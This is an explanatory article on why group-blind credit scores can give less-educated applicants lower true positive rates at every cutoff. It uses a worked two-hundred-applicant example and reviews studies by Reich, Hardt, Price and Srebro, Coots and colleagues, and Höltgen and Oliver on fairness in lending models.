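# Why group-blind credit scores can produce lower true positive rates for less-educated applicants at every cutoff

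## Scores, cutoffs and the rates used to judge them

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to repay borrowed money. Lenders in the United States use scores to decide whom to approve and at what interest rate, and the most common scores draw on a person's credit history, such as missed payments, outstanding debts and the age of their accounts. Federal law bars race, ethnicity, religion, sex and marital status from the calculation, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). A score computed without knowledge of an applicant's group can still treat groups differently, as Claire Lazar Reich (2021) showed with US survey data in *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information*. At every cutoff, a lender relying on a score built from assets, debt and income alone would reject a larger share of creditworthy people among the less educated than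 among the more educated.

### From a score to an approval

Developers of a credit score start with the records of a large sample of people on one date and check what happened to their accounts over the next 18 to 24 months. An account usually counts as bad if a payment fell more than 60 or 90 days behind. The developers use a statistical model, typically a logistic regression (a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome), to find the items in the records that best predicted which accounts went bad and to assign points to each item. The Federal Reserve reports that a typical model keeps only eight to fifteen items. The developers then add up the points and convert the total to a convenient scale, such as the 300 to 850 range of the widely used FICO score.

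A three-digit credit score corresponds to a probability of repayment. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives the example of a FICO score of 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans, which corresponded to an 82% chance of not defaulting in the paper's data. Because the probability is simpler to work with, "score" below means the estimated chance that an applicant will repay.

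In the simplest case, the lender then picks a cutoff and approves every applicant who scores at or above it. In practice, according to *Credit Card Lending*, the examiners' handbook from the US national bank supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), most large retail lenders automatically approve applicants with high scores and reject those with low ones. They send borderline cases to a human underwriter. Small banks tend to treat the score as one input among many. Many lenders also vary the interest rate with the score.

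No single cutoff applies across the industry, and cutoffs change. Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from US lenders, used to require a credit score of at least 620 from a single borrower whose loan went through its automated system. It dropped that requirement in November 2025, according to Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score* (2025). Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* describes the cutoff that replaced it, a minimum threshold on the company's own estimate of risk.

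Where should a lender that wants to make money put its cutoff? Suppose that a repaid loan earns one unit and a default costs *k* units. If an applicant will repay with probability *p*, approval brings in *p* on average and loses *k*(1 − *p*). Rejection brings in nothing and loses nothing. Approval therefore pays, or at least breaks even, when *p* ≥ *k*(1 − *p*), which rearranges to

*p* ≥ *k*/(*k* + 1).

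Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, derive this rule and apply it to a lender for whom a default is ten times as costly as a missed good loan, which gives a cutoff of 10/11, or about 0.9. A German dataset of loan applicants in the public UCI Machine Learning Repository comes with a penalty of 5 for accepting a bad customer and 1 for refusing a good one, which gives a cutoff of 5/6, or about 0.83. Conversely, a lender that breaks even at an 82% chance of repayment must lose about four and a half times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan.

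The formula depends only on the costs, not on the applicant's group, provided that the costs are the same for everyone and the score equals the true chance of repayment. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) make the same two assumptions for a more general version of the rule, which also allows for a benefit from each correct rejection. They consider a single threshold equitable in one sense, because it holds every individual to the same standard.

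### Two hundred applicants

This hypothetical example has two groups of 100 applicants each and a score that takes only three values. Group H has higher average repayment than group L. In Reich's data, group H has more than a high school education and group L has at most a high school education.

| Score | Applicants in H | Would repay | Applicants in L | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 50 | 10 |
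| 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 16 |
| All | 100 | 59 | 100 | 41 |

A creditworthy applicant is one who would repay. Of the 30 people in group L with a score of 0.5, 15 would repay and 15 would default, and nothing in the lender's data tells them apart. The score describes the pool of people who share it, not a degree of creditworthiness in each person.

The *base rate* of a group is the share of it that is creditworthy: 59% in H and 41% in L.

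The scores in the table are *calibrated within groups*: in each group, applicants with a given score repay at a rate equal to that score. At 0.2, four of 20 applicants repay in H and ten of 50 in L, a fifth in both. The repayment rate is half in both groups at 0.5 and four fifths in both at 0.8. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if the same score corresponded to different rates in different groups, decision-makers would have a clear incentive to treat people with that score differently by group.

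Real scores can misstate a group's average risk. The Federal Reserve matched 301,536 credit records with demographic data and found that Black borrowers, on average, fell seriously behind more often than other borrowers with similar scores, while recent immigrants did better than their scores implied. According to *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology lender, leaving protected characteristics out of a model can contribute to such errors, because the model may then overstate risk for some groups and understate it for others. The imaginary applicants' scores, however, are exactly right about risk in both groups, so any disadvantage for group L must have another source.

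A score is *group-blind* if it is computed without the group label. The scores in the table could be group-blind. For example, a developer could calculate them from income and debts, and two applicants with the same figures would get the same score whether they belonged to H or to L. But the inputs may still be correlated with the group, and when they are, the two groups can have very different score distributions. In the table, half of L have a score of 0.2, and half of H have a score of 0.8.

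### What happens at each cutoff

At a cutoff of 0.8, the lender approves 50 people from H and 20 from L. Four rates describe how well the lender has done, and it helps to note the denominator of each.

The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of a group's creditworthy applicants that the lender approves. It is 68% in H (40 of 59) and 39% in L (16 of 41). The false negative rate is the share of creditworthy applicants that the lender turns away. It equals one minus the TPR, so it is 32% in H and 61% in L.

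The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of a group's non-creditworthy applicants who are approved. Ten of the 41 future defaulters in H receive a loan (24%), compared with four of the 59 in L (7%).

The other two rates measure how often each kind of lender decision is right. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of approved applicants who would repay, which is 80% in both groups. The *negative predictive value* (NPV) is the share of rejected applicants who would default, which is 31 of 50 in H (62%) and 55 of 80 in L (69%).

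If the lender lowers the cutoff to 0.5, it approves 80 people from H and 50 from L, and all the rates move.

| | H, cutoff 0.8 | L, cutoff 0.8 | H, cutoff 0.5 | L, cutoff 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| TPR | 40/59 = 68% | 16/41 = 39% | 55/59 = 93% | 31/41 = 76% |
| FPR | 10/41 = 24% | 4/59 = 7% | 25/41 = 61% | 19/59 = 32% |
| PPV | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% | 55/80 = 69% | 31/50 = 62% |
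| NPV | 31/50 = 62% | 55/80 = 69% | 16/20 = 80% | 40/50 = 80% |

With three scores, 0.5 and 0.8 are the only cutoffs to compare. A cutoff of 0.2 approves everybody, and one above 0.8 approves nobody. Under the profit rule, a lender uses 0.8 if a default costs it more than one and up to four times the profit on a good loan, and 0.5 if a default costs between a quarter of that profit and all of it. Creditworthy members of L fare worse at both cutoffs, with a TPR gap of 29 percentage points at 0.8 and 18 at 0.5.

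The first table shows that the gap in true positive rates arises because creditworthy people in L tend to have lower scores than those in H. Of the 59 creditworthy people in H, 40 have the top score and only four have the bottom score, 0.2. Of the 41 in L, 16 have the top score and ten, about a quarter, have the bottom one, along with 40 people who would default. A lender that rejects everyone with a score of 0.2 correctly turns down those 40 but also turns down the ten who would repay.

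Calibration applies to each score separately, so it does not guarantee equal predictive values when a cutoff groups several scores together. At a cutoff of 0.8, the PPV is the same in both groups because every approved applicant has the same score, and calibration fixes the repayment rate at that score. At a cutoff of 0.5, the approved applicants have different scores. In H, 50 of the 80 have a score of 0.8, compared with only 20 of the 50 in L, so the PPV is higher in H even though the scores are calibrated in both groups. Actual FICO scores show the same pattern. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), the most accurate classifier for white and Black borrowers had a PPV of 91% for the white group and 79% for the Black group, while its NPV was lower for the white group, at 80% against 87%.

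A lender can compute its PPV from its own records, which show whether the people it approved repaid. The TPR, FPR and NPV also depend on whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) points out that lenders typically have no repayment outcomes for those applicants. The lender with the cutoff at 0.8 could see from its records that 80% of borrowers in each group repaid, but not that it was approving 39% of the creditworthy applicants in L and 68% of those in H.

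### Two complaints

Someone in group L might object that the lender approves 50 applicants from H and only 20 from L. The standard for comparing overall approvals is called independence, demographic parity or statistical parity. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) defines it as an equal share of each group scoring above the cutoff. The lender can reply that fewer people in L would repay. Reich does not find lower approval rates alarming in themselves, because they could reflect a real difference in the ability to repay.

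The same person could also object that the lender turns away 25 of the 41 people in L who would repay, but only 19 of the 59 in H who would. The lender cannot answer this by citing the base rate, because the comparison leaves out everyone who would default. The objection is based on *equal opportunity*, Hardt, Price and Srebro's name for the requirement that true positive rates be the same in all groups.

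Both objections apply in the table, as in much real lending, so they are easy to confuse, but either can hold without the other. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly the 59 people in H and the 41 in L who will repay. Approvals would still be unequal, but the TPR would be 100% in both groups. If the lender instead used a cutoff of 0.8 for H and 0.5 for L, it would approve 50 people from each group, which would resolve the objection about overall approvals. But the TPR would be 68% in H and 76% in L, so creditworthy members of H would now be the ones with a grievance.

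American fair lending practice has mostly focused on gaps between groups in overall outcomes. *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, a law article, criticizes this focus on approval rates and interest rates as too narrow because it neglects how accurately a model identifies creditworthy applicants.

At both cutoffs, a future defaulter in H is more likely to get a loan than a future defaulter in L, which also raises a question of fairness. Reich gives these false positives less weight than false negatives. A false negative denies a qualified person an opportunity, whereas it is hard to say why defaulters in one group should be owed as many loans as defaulters in another. Her result about education therefore concerns true positive rates, which reflect how often people like the 25 in group L who would have repaid are denied loans.

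## The credit example: what was found for less-educated applicants

Reich's evidence comes from the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), in which the US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of households about their income, property, debts and use of government programs. The Bureau interviews the same people each year about the previous calendar year. The panel Reich used began in 2014 with 29,550 households (Zippel and Sherman, 2022, *The Incidence of Material Hardship over Multiple Years Among Families with Children*).

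The survey did not include loan applicants, so Reich treated the adults in it as applicants and used their household bills to decide who was creditworthy. In the current version of the paper, from October 2024, an adult counts as creditworthy if they paid their rent, mortgage and utilities in every month of 2014. A logistic regression estimated each adult's probability of paying from total assets, total debt and monthly income. Reich left education and all other demographic data out of the model and used education only afterwards, to compare the groups. Group H was the 55% of the sample who had studied beyond high school, and group L was everyone else.

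Reich then calculated the share of each group that a hypothetical lender would approve at every possible cutoff. At each one, group L had a lower approval rate, a lower TPR and a lower FPR than group H. The lender would therefore approve a larger share of H than of L, both among people who had paid all their bills and among people who had missed a payment.

A lower true positive rate at every cutoff means that, wherever the lender sets the cutoff, a larger share of creditworthy people fall below it in the less-educated group than in the more-educated group. A lender using this score therefore cannot close the gap by moving a single cutoff for both groups, unless it approves everyone or no one.

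### Two versions of the experiment

Reich first posted the paper in February 2021 and revised it in October 2024, and the experiment is not the same in both versions. The earlier one, Reich's *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (2021), predicts whether people paid their bills in 2016 from answers they had given two years before. About 93% of H and 89% of L reported paying. Reich fitted the model to one part of the sample and tested it on another part that it had not seen. The three inputs, the 55% share for H and the result are the same as in 2024. (One sentence in the earlier version gives the direction of the gap the wrong way round, but the rest of the paper is consistent.)

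The difference in timing matters because a lender has to predict future payments, as the 2021 version does. The 2024 version measures payment during 2014 and cites only the survey's second wave, which covers that same year. According to the Census Bureau's *SIPP Content*, the survey values assets and debts as of the last day of the period it asks about. If Reich also took the inputs from the second wave, the model used a person's savings at the end of December to estimate whether they had paid the rent in March. A household that fell behind in March may have used up its savings or borrowed by December, so its low assets could be a result of falling behind rather than an early sign of it. The score would then look more accurate than a real forecast.

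The 2024 version also does not mention a separate test sample. This is a smaller worry, since a model with only three inputs is unlikely to overfit a large survey. Still, the 2021 version is better evidence of what happens when a lender tries to forecast repayment.

This evidence comes from a weak score, though. The earlier version reports a mean squared error of 0.098 for group L, which is the average squared difference between a person's score and the outcome, counted as 1 for someone who paid and 0 for someone who did not. If the lender had ignored assets, debt and income and given everyone in L a score of 0.89, the mean squared error would have been 0.89 × 0.11, also about 0.098. By this measure, the three inputs did little to distinguish the people in L who would pay from those who would not.

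Some of that is probably unavoidable, because household finances change a lot in two years. Zippel and Sherman studied households with children in the same panel from 2014 to 2016. Income fell by a quarter or more from one year to the next at least once for 38% of households in the bottom third by income, 37% in the middle third and 45% in the top third. The share of households that could not pay for housing at some point in the three years was more than double the share in a single year, and the same was true of utilities, so to a large extent different households were in trouble in different years.

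### Eight hundred inputs instead of three

Reich and Vijaykumar ran a related experiment on the same survey that bears on whether the gap would persist in a score with far more information. They matched adults' answers about 2014 with their answers about 2016, fitted models to about 18,000 people and tested them on about 8,000 others. One model used more than 800 hand-picked "non-sensitive" variables on assets, debts, income and employment. They estimated it with LASSO, a form of regression that drops inputs that add little. The lender's cutoff is about 0.9.

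| | Group H | Group L |
|---|---|---|
| Paid all bills in 2016 | 93% | 89% |
| TPR | 60.3% | 51.8% |
| FPR | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Approved (calculated from the rows above) | 57% | 49% |

The true positive rate is again lower in L than in H. Out of every 1,000 creditworthy people, the lender rejects 397 in H and 482 in L. The figures imply that about 87% of all the people it rejects in H, and 84% in L, would have repaid. Lending to them would still lose money on average, because one default wipes out the profit on ten good loans.

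The false positive rates go the other way from Reich's, with people in L who would miss a payment slightly more likely to be approved than their counterparts in H. Reich and Vijaykumar do not give standard errors for these rates, but the size of their test sample allows a rough calculation. The sample contained roughly 4,200 creditworthy people in H and 3,100 in L, which puts the standard error of the TPR gap at about 1.2 percentage points. The gap of 8.5 points is about seven times that. The FPRs depend on far fewer people, because only about 310 in H and 390 in L had missed a payment. The FPR gap is 2.8 points and its standard error is about 3, so the gap could be due to sampling error.

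This calculation overstates the precision of the estimates because it treats every adult as an independent observation, when adults in the same household have the same bills. But even if the sample were effectively half as large, the TPR gap would be about five standard errors. The reversal in the FPRs could easily be due to chance.

Another difference between the groups in the table is less likely to be due to chance. In H, people who would repay are 40 percentage points more likely to be approved than people who would not, but in L they are only 29 points more likely. At this cutoff, the score was worse at separating good risks from bad ones in L, which put L's creditworthy members at a disadvantage beyond their group's lower average repayment rate.

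These scores may not be entirely group-blind. Reich and Vijaykumar describe sorting each group's scores into 50 bins and replacing the scores in each bin with the share of people in it who paid. If they also did this for the 800-variable model, as their description suggests, the group label affected the scores at that stage, even though it was not an input to the regression. Reich's three-input experiment does not include this step.

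Neither version of Reich's own paper gives standard errors for its curves. If the 2021 test sample was about as large as Reich and Vijaykumar's, a TPR gap of several percentage points at middle cutoffs would be much larger than sampling error. The claim is less certain at cutoffs where a lender approves almost everyone or almost no one. Both groups' rates are then close to 100% or close to zero, and the order of the two curves depends on a few people. "At every cutoff" is best read as describing this sample, in which the two curves do not cross. The false positive curves need the most caution because so few people missed a payment.

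### Bills in place of loans

Survey respondents report whether their household was unable to pay the rent or mortgage, or the gas, oil or electricity bill, at any time during the year, which is not the same as whether they would repay a loan. Being unable to pay one bill on one occasion is enough for a person to count as not creditworthy, whereas developers of credit scores usually wait until a payment is 60 or 90 days late. A household that owns its home outright can only miss utility bills. People may also pay the bills that keep the heating on and leave a credit card unpaid. A borrower would also have had a loan payment to make each month, in addition to the bills the person in the survey had.

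The question is also about households, while the experiment is about individual adults. One member of the household, whom the Census Bureau calls the reference person, normally answers for everyone in it. A married couple therefore has a single outcome, even if only one spouse went to college. Such couples make the repayment rates of H and L more alike. Sharing an outcome may also affect the TPRs. If the model used each adult's own income, someone who earns little but is married to a high earner would get a low score and yet count as creditworthy, because the household pays its bills. If such people are more common in one group, that group will have more false negatives for a reason that has little to do with lending.

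Many people also left the survey before it ended. The weighted response rate had fallen to 39.8% by the fourth wave, which supplied the 2016 outcomes, and Reich and Vijaykumar dropped the adults who did not respond. Zippel and Sherman note that people who leave tend to have characteristics associated with more hardship, so the repayment rates of 93% and 89% are probably somewhat too high for the population. The effect on the gap between the groups is hard to guess, because it depends on whether those who left had lower or higher scores than similar people who stayed.

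Reich's three inputs also differ from a lender's in that they include no credit history. A credit history might reveal many of the careful payers among people with low incomes and few assets, but it might equally carry over the effects of past hardship. The survey experiment cannot show which effect is larger, so the size of its gap is not a reliable estimate of the gap in any actual lender's decisions.

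Everybody in the survey had bills to pay, so Reich knows the outcome for all of them, including the people the imaginary lender would have rejected. A real lender lacks outcomes for the people it rejects, so it cannot calculate a true positive rate.

With a cutoff of 0.8 in the example of two hundred imaginary applicants, the lender sees 40 people in H and 16 in L repay, but it has no outcomes for the 50 people it rejected in H and the 80 in L. If none of those people would have repaid, the TPR was 100% in both groups. If all of them would have, it was 40 out of 90 in H (44%) and 16 out of 96 in L (17%). The lender's records are compatible with both extremes and everything in between.

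The lender could estimate the missing repayment outcomes by assuming that the people it rejected would have repaid at the rates their scores indicate. This gives the right answer in the imaginary example because the scores there are exactly right. A real lender has usually built or checked its score on people who were given credit, and it cannot confirm from its own records that the score is also right for those who were not. If rejected people in L would repay more often than their scores indicate, the lender will undercount the creditworthy people it is turning away and overestimate L's TPR, which could hide the problem it is looking for.

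A lender could learn whether applicants below the cutoff would repay by approving a random sample of them, but this would lead to more defaults. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* acknowledges that its criterion requires observed outcomes, and that the measurement of those outcomes may itself be unreliable or biased.

Credit bureaus partly solve this problem because they collect records from many lenders. A person rejected by one bank may have a car loan or credit card from another lender, and the bureau can see whether they defaulted on it. These records still leave out people with no credit history and provide little information about those whom every lender has refused.

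### An older case: race and FICO scores

An earlier demonstration, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), looked for the same kind of gap between racial groups in real credit scores. The scores dated from 2003 and came from the credit bureau TransUnion, which calculated them with a FICO model. The data came from the Federal Reserve's study of credit scoring. Anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account counted as a defaulter.

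The authors had aggregate figures, not individual records. For each score in each group, they had the number of people and the share who did not default. Responsibly's *Demo*, a guide to a software package for measuring fairness, uses the same source and counts 174,047 people in the four groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white).

Hardt, Price and Srebro first considered a lender that uses a single cutoff for everybody. They assumed that loans break even at the common cutoff of 620, where the chance of no default is 82%. Among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. Hardt, Price and Srebro chart the true positive rates without printing the values, but they describe the difference as significant.

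The 82% is based on defaults on any account a person had. The chance of default on a particular new loan at the same score was only about 2%, so prime lenders were not accepting an 18% risk of losing their money. The authors chose the broader measure because a higher default rate makes the differences between fairness criteria easier to see. Their lender is therefore partly hypothetical, like Reich's, although the scores are real.

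The groups' scores differed widely. The Federal Reserve had converted them to a scale from 0 to 100. According to the figures in Responsibly's guide, 7.9% of Black people scored 2 or less, compared with 1.8% of white people. About 1% of white people scored above 98, compared with about 0.1% of Black people.

The Federal Reserve found that Black borrowers defaulted more often than others with similar scores, so the score did not overstate their risk. Among people with a score of 2, the share who avoided default was 2.1% for Black people and 3.8% for white people. At a score of 98, the shares were 98.2% and 99.0%. Correcting the score for this difference would have lowered Black applicants' scores relative to white applicants'. Fewer Black applicants would then have passed the cutoff, which would have widened the gap in true positive rates.

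The score was also less accurate for minority groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro plotted each group's TPR against its FPR as the cutoff moved, which gives an ROC curve. A higher curve means that a lender can approve more creditworthy people for the same rate of mistaken approvals. White people had the highest curve. In the FICO data, creditworthy people in the group with lower repayment tended to have lower scores, and the score was also worse at identifying them. Both also seem to have been true in Reich and Vijaykumar's survey data.

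These data are more than twenty years old, and scoring models and credit markets have changed since. More recent work suggests the problem persists. Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022), in *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, studied predictions of consumer default for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and found gaps in true positive rates between lower-income neighborhoods and others. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a widely used score with their own machine-learning model and found that the commercial score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores. Their model was more accurate, particularly for young, low-income and minority borrowers, because it handled the poor-quality data in their records better.

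## What a group-blind score leaves out and what it keeps

Reich's model had no information about anyone's education, but it still gave less-educated people lower scores. Developers can mean quite different things by "blind," so whether such a score counts as blind depends on the definition.

### Three meanings of "blind"

The least demanding version of group-blindness is to withhold the group label, as Reich did. A stricter version is to also withhold close substitutes for the label, which for education might include occupation or student loans. The most demanding version requires the inputs to be statistically independent of the group, so that every combination of inputs is equally common in H and L.

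The two groups are guaranteed to have the same distribution of scores only if the inputs are independent of group. In that case, each combination of income, debt and assets is as common in L as in H, so each score is too, whatever the formula. Withholding the label doesn't remove differences in these inputs between the groups, so the scores can still differ. In the example of two hundred applicants, 50 of the 70 people with a score of 0.8 belong to H, and 50 of the 70 with a score of 0.2 belong to L. Anyone who saw only those scores could guess the group correctly for 100 of these 140 people. The same scores could have arisen from income and debt alone, even if the developer had removed every close substitute for the label.

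Independence would therefore bar income, debt and assets from a credit score wherever they differ between the groups. Reich observes that a group's disadvantage usually shows up in many variables, including ones that a good prediction needs. Checking each input separately would not ensure independence, because two groups could have the same spread of incomes and the same spread of debts, yet differ in how often a large debt goes with a small income. A developer could remove the difference in incomes by replacing each person's income with their rank within their own group, but that calculation requires the group label, which a group-blind score is not supposed to use.

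If 59% of H and 41% of L would repay, a score with the same distribution in both groups must be wrong about at least one of them, because its average is the same in both. The groups would have equal approval rates, but their true positive rates could still differ.

### When the label adds nothing

Let *A* stand for an applicant's ability to repay, *X* for the inputs to the score and *G* for the group. E[*A*|*X*] is the average ability of people with the same inputs. If *A* is simply 1 for those who would repay and 0 for everyone else, this average is the probability of repayment. Reich's model of the lender assumes that

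E[*A*|*X*, *G*] = E[*A*|*X*].

Suppose people with the same inputs have the same average ability to repay, whichever group they belong to. The groups can still differ greatly in their overall ability to repay, as long as the inputs account for the whole difference. For example, people who left education after high school might repay less often overall because they earn less, but as often as college graduates with the same income, debts and assets.

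Now suppose the condition holds and the lender can see the label. Its best estimate for an applicant with inputs *x* in group *g* becomes E[*A*|*X* = *x*, *G* = *g*]. By the condition, this equals E[*A*|*X* = *x*], the estimate the lender already had. The break-even cutoff, *k*/(*k* + 1), also stays the same because it depends only on the lender's costs. The lender therefore approves the same people with or without the label, and both groups keep their true positive rates.

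The two hundred applicants satisfy the condition if the lender's only input is the score. Sixty of them have a score of 0.5, and half of those sixty would repay in each group. A lender that learned which 30 belonged to L would have no reason to treat them differently. At a cutoff of 0.8, the TPR gap is 29 percentage points whether or not the lender knows each applicant's group.

This argument assumes that the lender uses the label only to predict repayment. A lender that wanted to close the gap could also use the label to set a separate cutoff for each group, but not if the label were withheld.

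Under the same condition, a blind score also preserves the average difference between the groups. In Reich's proof, E[*A*|*X*] equals E[*A*|*X*, *G*], so a group's average score is the average of E[*A*|*X*, *G*] over its members. That average equals E[*A*|*G*], the group's average ability. Among the two hundred applicants, the average score is 0.59 in H and 0.41 in L, equal to the two base rates. Individual scores are drawn toward these group averages even though group membership is not an input to the model.

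The condition is stricter than calibration within groups, which compares people with the same score rather than the same inputs. Suppose that in each group, half of the people with a score of 0.5 rent their home and half own it. Renters repay 60% of the time in L and 40% in H, while owners repay 40% of the time in L and 60% in H. Half of the people with this score repay in each group, so the score is calibrated in both. But a lender that knew the group as well as the inputs could predict repayment better.

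Reich does not test whether assets, debt and income satisfy the condition in the survey data. Education may well provide information that these three inputs do not, such as how steady a person's job is.

### When the inputs miss part of the difference

When people with the same inputs repay at different rates depending on their group, a group-blind score gives them all the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by how many people with those inputs belong to each group. The score is therefore too high for the group that repays less often and too low for the other. The error is larger for whichever group is less common among people with those inputs.

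Such an error can help or hurt the lower-scoring group. Suppose 30 of the 60 people with a score of 0.5 would repay, as before, but those 30 are now unevenly divided between H and L. A lender that saw the group label would score one group 0.6 and the other 0.4, instead of giving everyone 0.5.

| Would repay, of the 30 in each group who score 0.5 | Cutoff | TPR without the label | TPR with the label |
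|---|---|---|---|
| 18 in H, 12 in L | 0.5 | H 94%, L 74% | H 94%, L 42% |
| 12 in H, 18 in L | 0.6 | H 71%, L 36% | H 71%, L 77% |

In the first case, the blind score overestimates how likely these members of L are to repay, so all 30 get loans that a lender who knew their group would refuse. Twelve of them would repay, which is why the blind score raises L's true positive rate. In the second case, the blind score underestimates them, so the lender rejects 18 creditworthy people in L whom it would have approved had it known their group. Using the group label would have more than closed the gap in true positive rates.

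*A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, by Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, found errors in both directions in the loans of a large US online platform. The study examined 79,251 three-year personal loans that the platform arranged in 2019. The platform's software set approvals and interest rates with no human involvement. The platform had no record of borrowers' race or gender, so it estimated race from surnames and addresses and gender from first names. The researchers used the resulting probabilities as weights.

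They first compared the returns on loans to different groups. A lender that judges risk correctly charges riskier borrowers more, so its loans should earn about the same return in every group. Default rates would be a poorer test, because they can differ between groups even if the lender judges everyone's risk perfectly. Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, but loans to Black borrowers returned only 7.7%. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. So, relative to their risk, Black borrowers had been paying less than the other three groups, and men less than women.

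The platform would not share its risk score, so the researchers trained their own model on the same inputs, without race or gender, and tested it on loans they had held back from training. The model underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. It was about right for the other racial groups and for men. The platform's own interest rates showed the same pattern. Among people paying the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

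Two other explanations did not fit. The platform did not seem to be deliberately accepting lower returns from safer groups, since its target returns for Black borrowers and men were among the highest. The pattern also did not seem to come from these borrowers being better at shopping around, since it remained when the researchers estimated what returns would have been if everyone had taken the first offer.

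Adding race and gender to the model corrected the errors. Coots and colleagues estimate that if a lender used the corrected scores, its approval rate would fall by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and rise by 1.5 points for women. They also estimate that average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers. Withholding the label therefore affected Black applicants as in the first row of the table, and women more as in the second.

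The evidence about the platform's own score is indirect and covers only people who received loans, so it can't be used to calculate true positive rates. But race and gender were still relevant to the prediction even though the platform used both traditional credit data and less conventional information, so using many inputs does not guarantee Reich's condition.

The study did not examine education. If less-educated people repay less often than others with the same finances, then a score like Reich's overestimates their chance of repaying, and a lender that took education into account would approve fewer of them. If they repay more often, the blind score underestimates that chance and contributes to their lower true positive rate.

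### Equally accurate models with different gaps

Leaving out a label that helps predict repayment should make a model less accurate, but the loss can be tiny. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, compared models with and without protected traits such as sex and race. They measured accuracy as the share of people a model classifies correctly at a cutoff of 0.5. They measured fairness by the gap between groups in positive classifications, which for a lender would be approvals.

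Their main concern is logistic regression, which adds up the contributions of the inputs on the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not). A group label shifts everyone in the group by the same amount on this scale, but the resulting change in probability varies. Adding 0.75 to the log-odds raises a 90% probability to 95%, but a 50% probability to 68%. An adjustment that is right for a group on average can therefore be much too large for some of its members.

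In an example from Höltgen and Oliver, a model used education and sex in New York census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000. A woman needed a master's degree for a positive prediction, while a man needed only an associate's degree. A model that left out sex was nearly as accurate (69.9% against 70.0%) and had a much smaller gap between men and women.

They also consider a developer who deletes the group term from a fitted logistic regression that penalizes the disadvantaged group. They prove that, at a cutoff of 0.5, the gap in approval rates shrinks by the share of that group whose scores newly reach the cutoff, unless the change is large enough to reverse the gap. The proof covers only approval rates at that cutoff, but part of the reasoning extends to other cutoffs and to true positive rates. Deleting the penalty raises every score in L and leaves every score in H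 unchanged, so L's approval rate and TPR cannot fall at any cutoff. The gain depends on how many people in L were just below the cutoff.

Reich fitted the model without education from the start, so its weights on income and assets can absorb some of the group difference that an education label would otherwise have captured. The guarantee for a deleted penalty therefore does not apply to it.

Models can approve different people and still be almost equally accurate, because reversing a borderline decision changes accuracy very little. When the cutoff is 0.5, rejecting someone with a 45% chance of repaying is right 55% of the time, and approving them would be right 45% of the time. If enough applicants were this close to the cutoff, a developer could reverse the decisions for 10% of all applicants and lose only one percentage point of accuracy. Höltgen and Oliver prove a general limit of this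 kind. A lender with a cutoff of 0.9 would lose the least money by reversing decisions about people with close to a 90% chance of repaying, since loans to them roughly break even.

This leaves a developer some choice even among blind models. Take the two hundred applicants again, with a lender that breaks even at 0.5 and has enough money for only 100 loans. It lends to the 70 people with a score of 0.8 and has to choose 30 of the 60 with a score of 0.5. Suppose that 20 of the 30 in L rent their homes and the other ten own them, that in H the numbers are reversed, and that half of each subgroup would repay. If the lender picks the owners, the TPR is 85% in H and 51% in L. If it picks the renters, the TPR is 76% in H and 63% in L. Either way, 71 of the 100 loans are repaid, so picking the renters narrows the gap from 34 points to 13 at no cost to the lender, although creditworthy homeowners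 who are turned down might reasonably complain.

The formula for choosing renters doesn't use a group label, but the developer needs group data to find out that choosing renters narrows the gap. A blind model is also more constrained than one that uses the label, because it must treat people with identical inputs the same way.

Höltgen and Oliver tested models on two US census datasets and one dataset on unemployed people in Switzerland. Removing the protected trait reduced accuracy by less than 1%, and sometimes increased it, while the gap in positive classifications usually shrank by 15% to 80%. None of the data concerned loans, and the study compared models with and without the trait, not different blind models. The small loss of accuracy does not contradict the findings on the lending platform, because a modest error in estimated risk may leave most yes-or-no classifications unchanged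 but still matter to a lender that uses the estimate to set an interest rate.

### What US credit law requires

Lenders leave out race and gender mainly because the law requires it. Using them to assess a borrower is *disparate treatment*, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids even when it would make the prediction more accurate. Coots and colleagues note that lenders generally may not collect this information from applicants for loans other than mortgages, which is why the platform had to guess it from names. Without it, a lender cannot easily check whether its blind score is accurate for each group.

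Education is not a trait that ECOA protects, so a lender may use it. PolicyRisk's *CFPB Tweaks Credit Rules to Fight Hidden Lender Biases* lists the protected traits, which include race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance. One reason to leave education out anyway is that it is correlated with race, so a lender that used it could face a claim of *disparate impact*.

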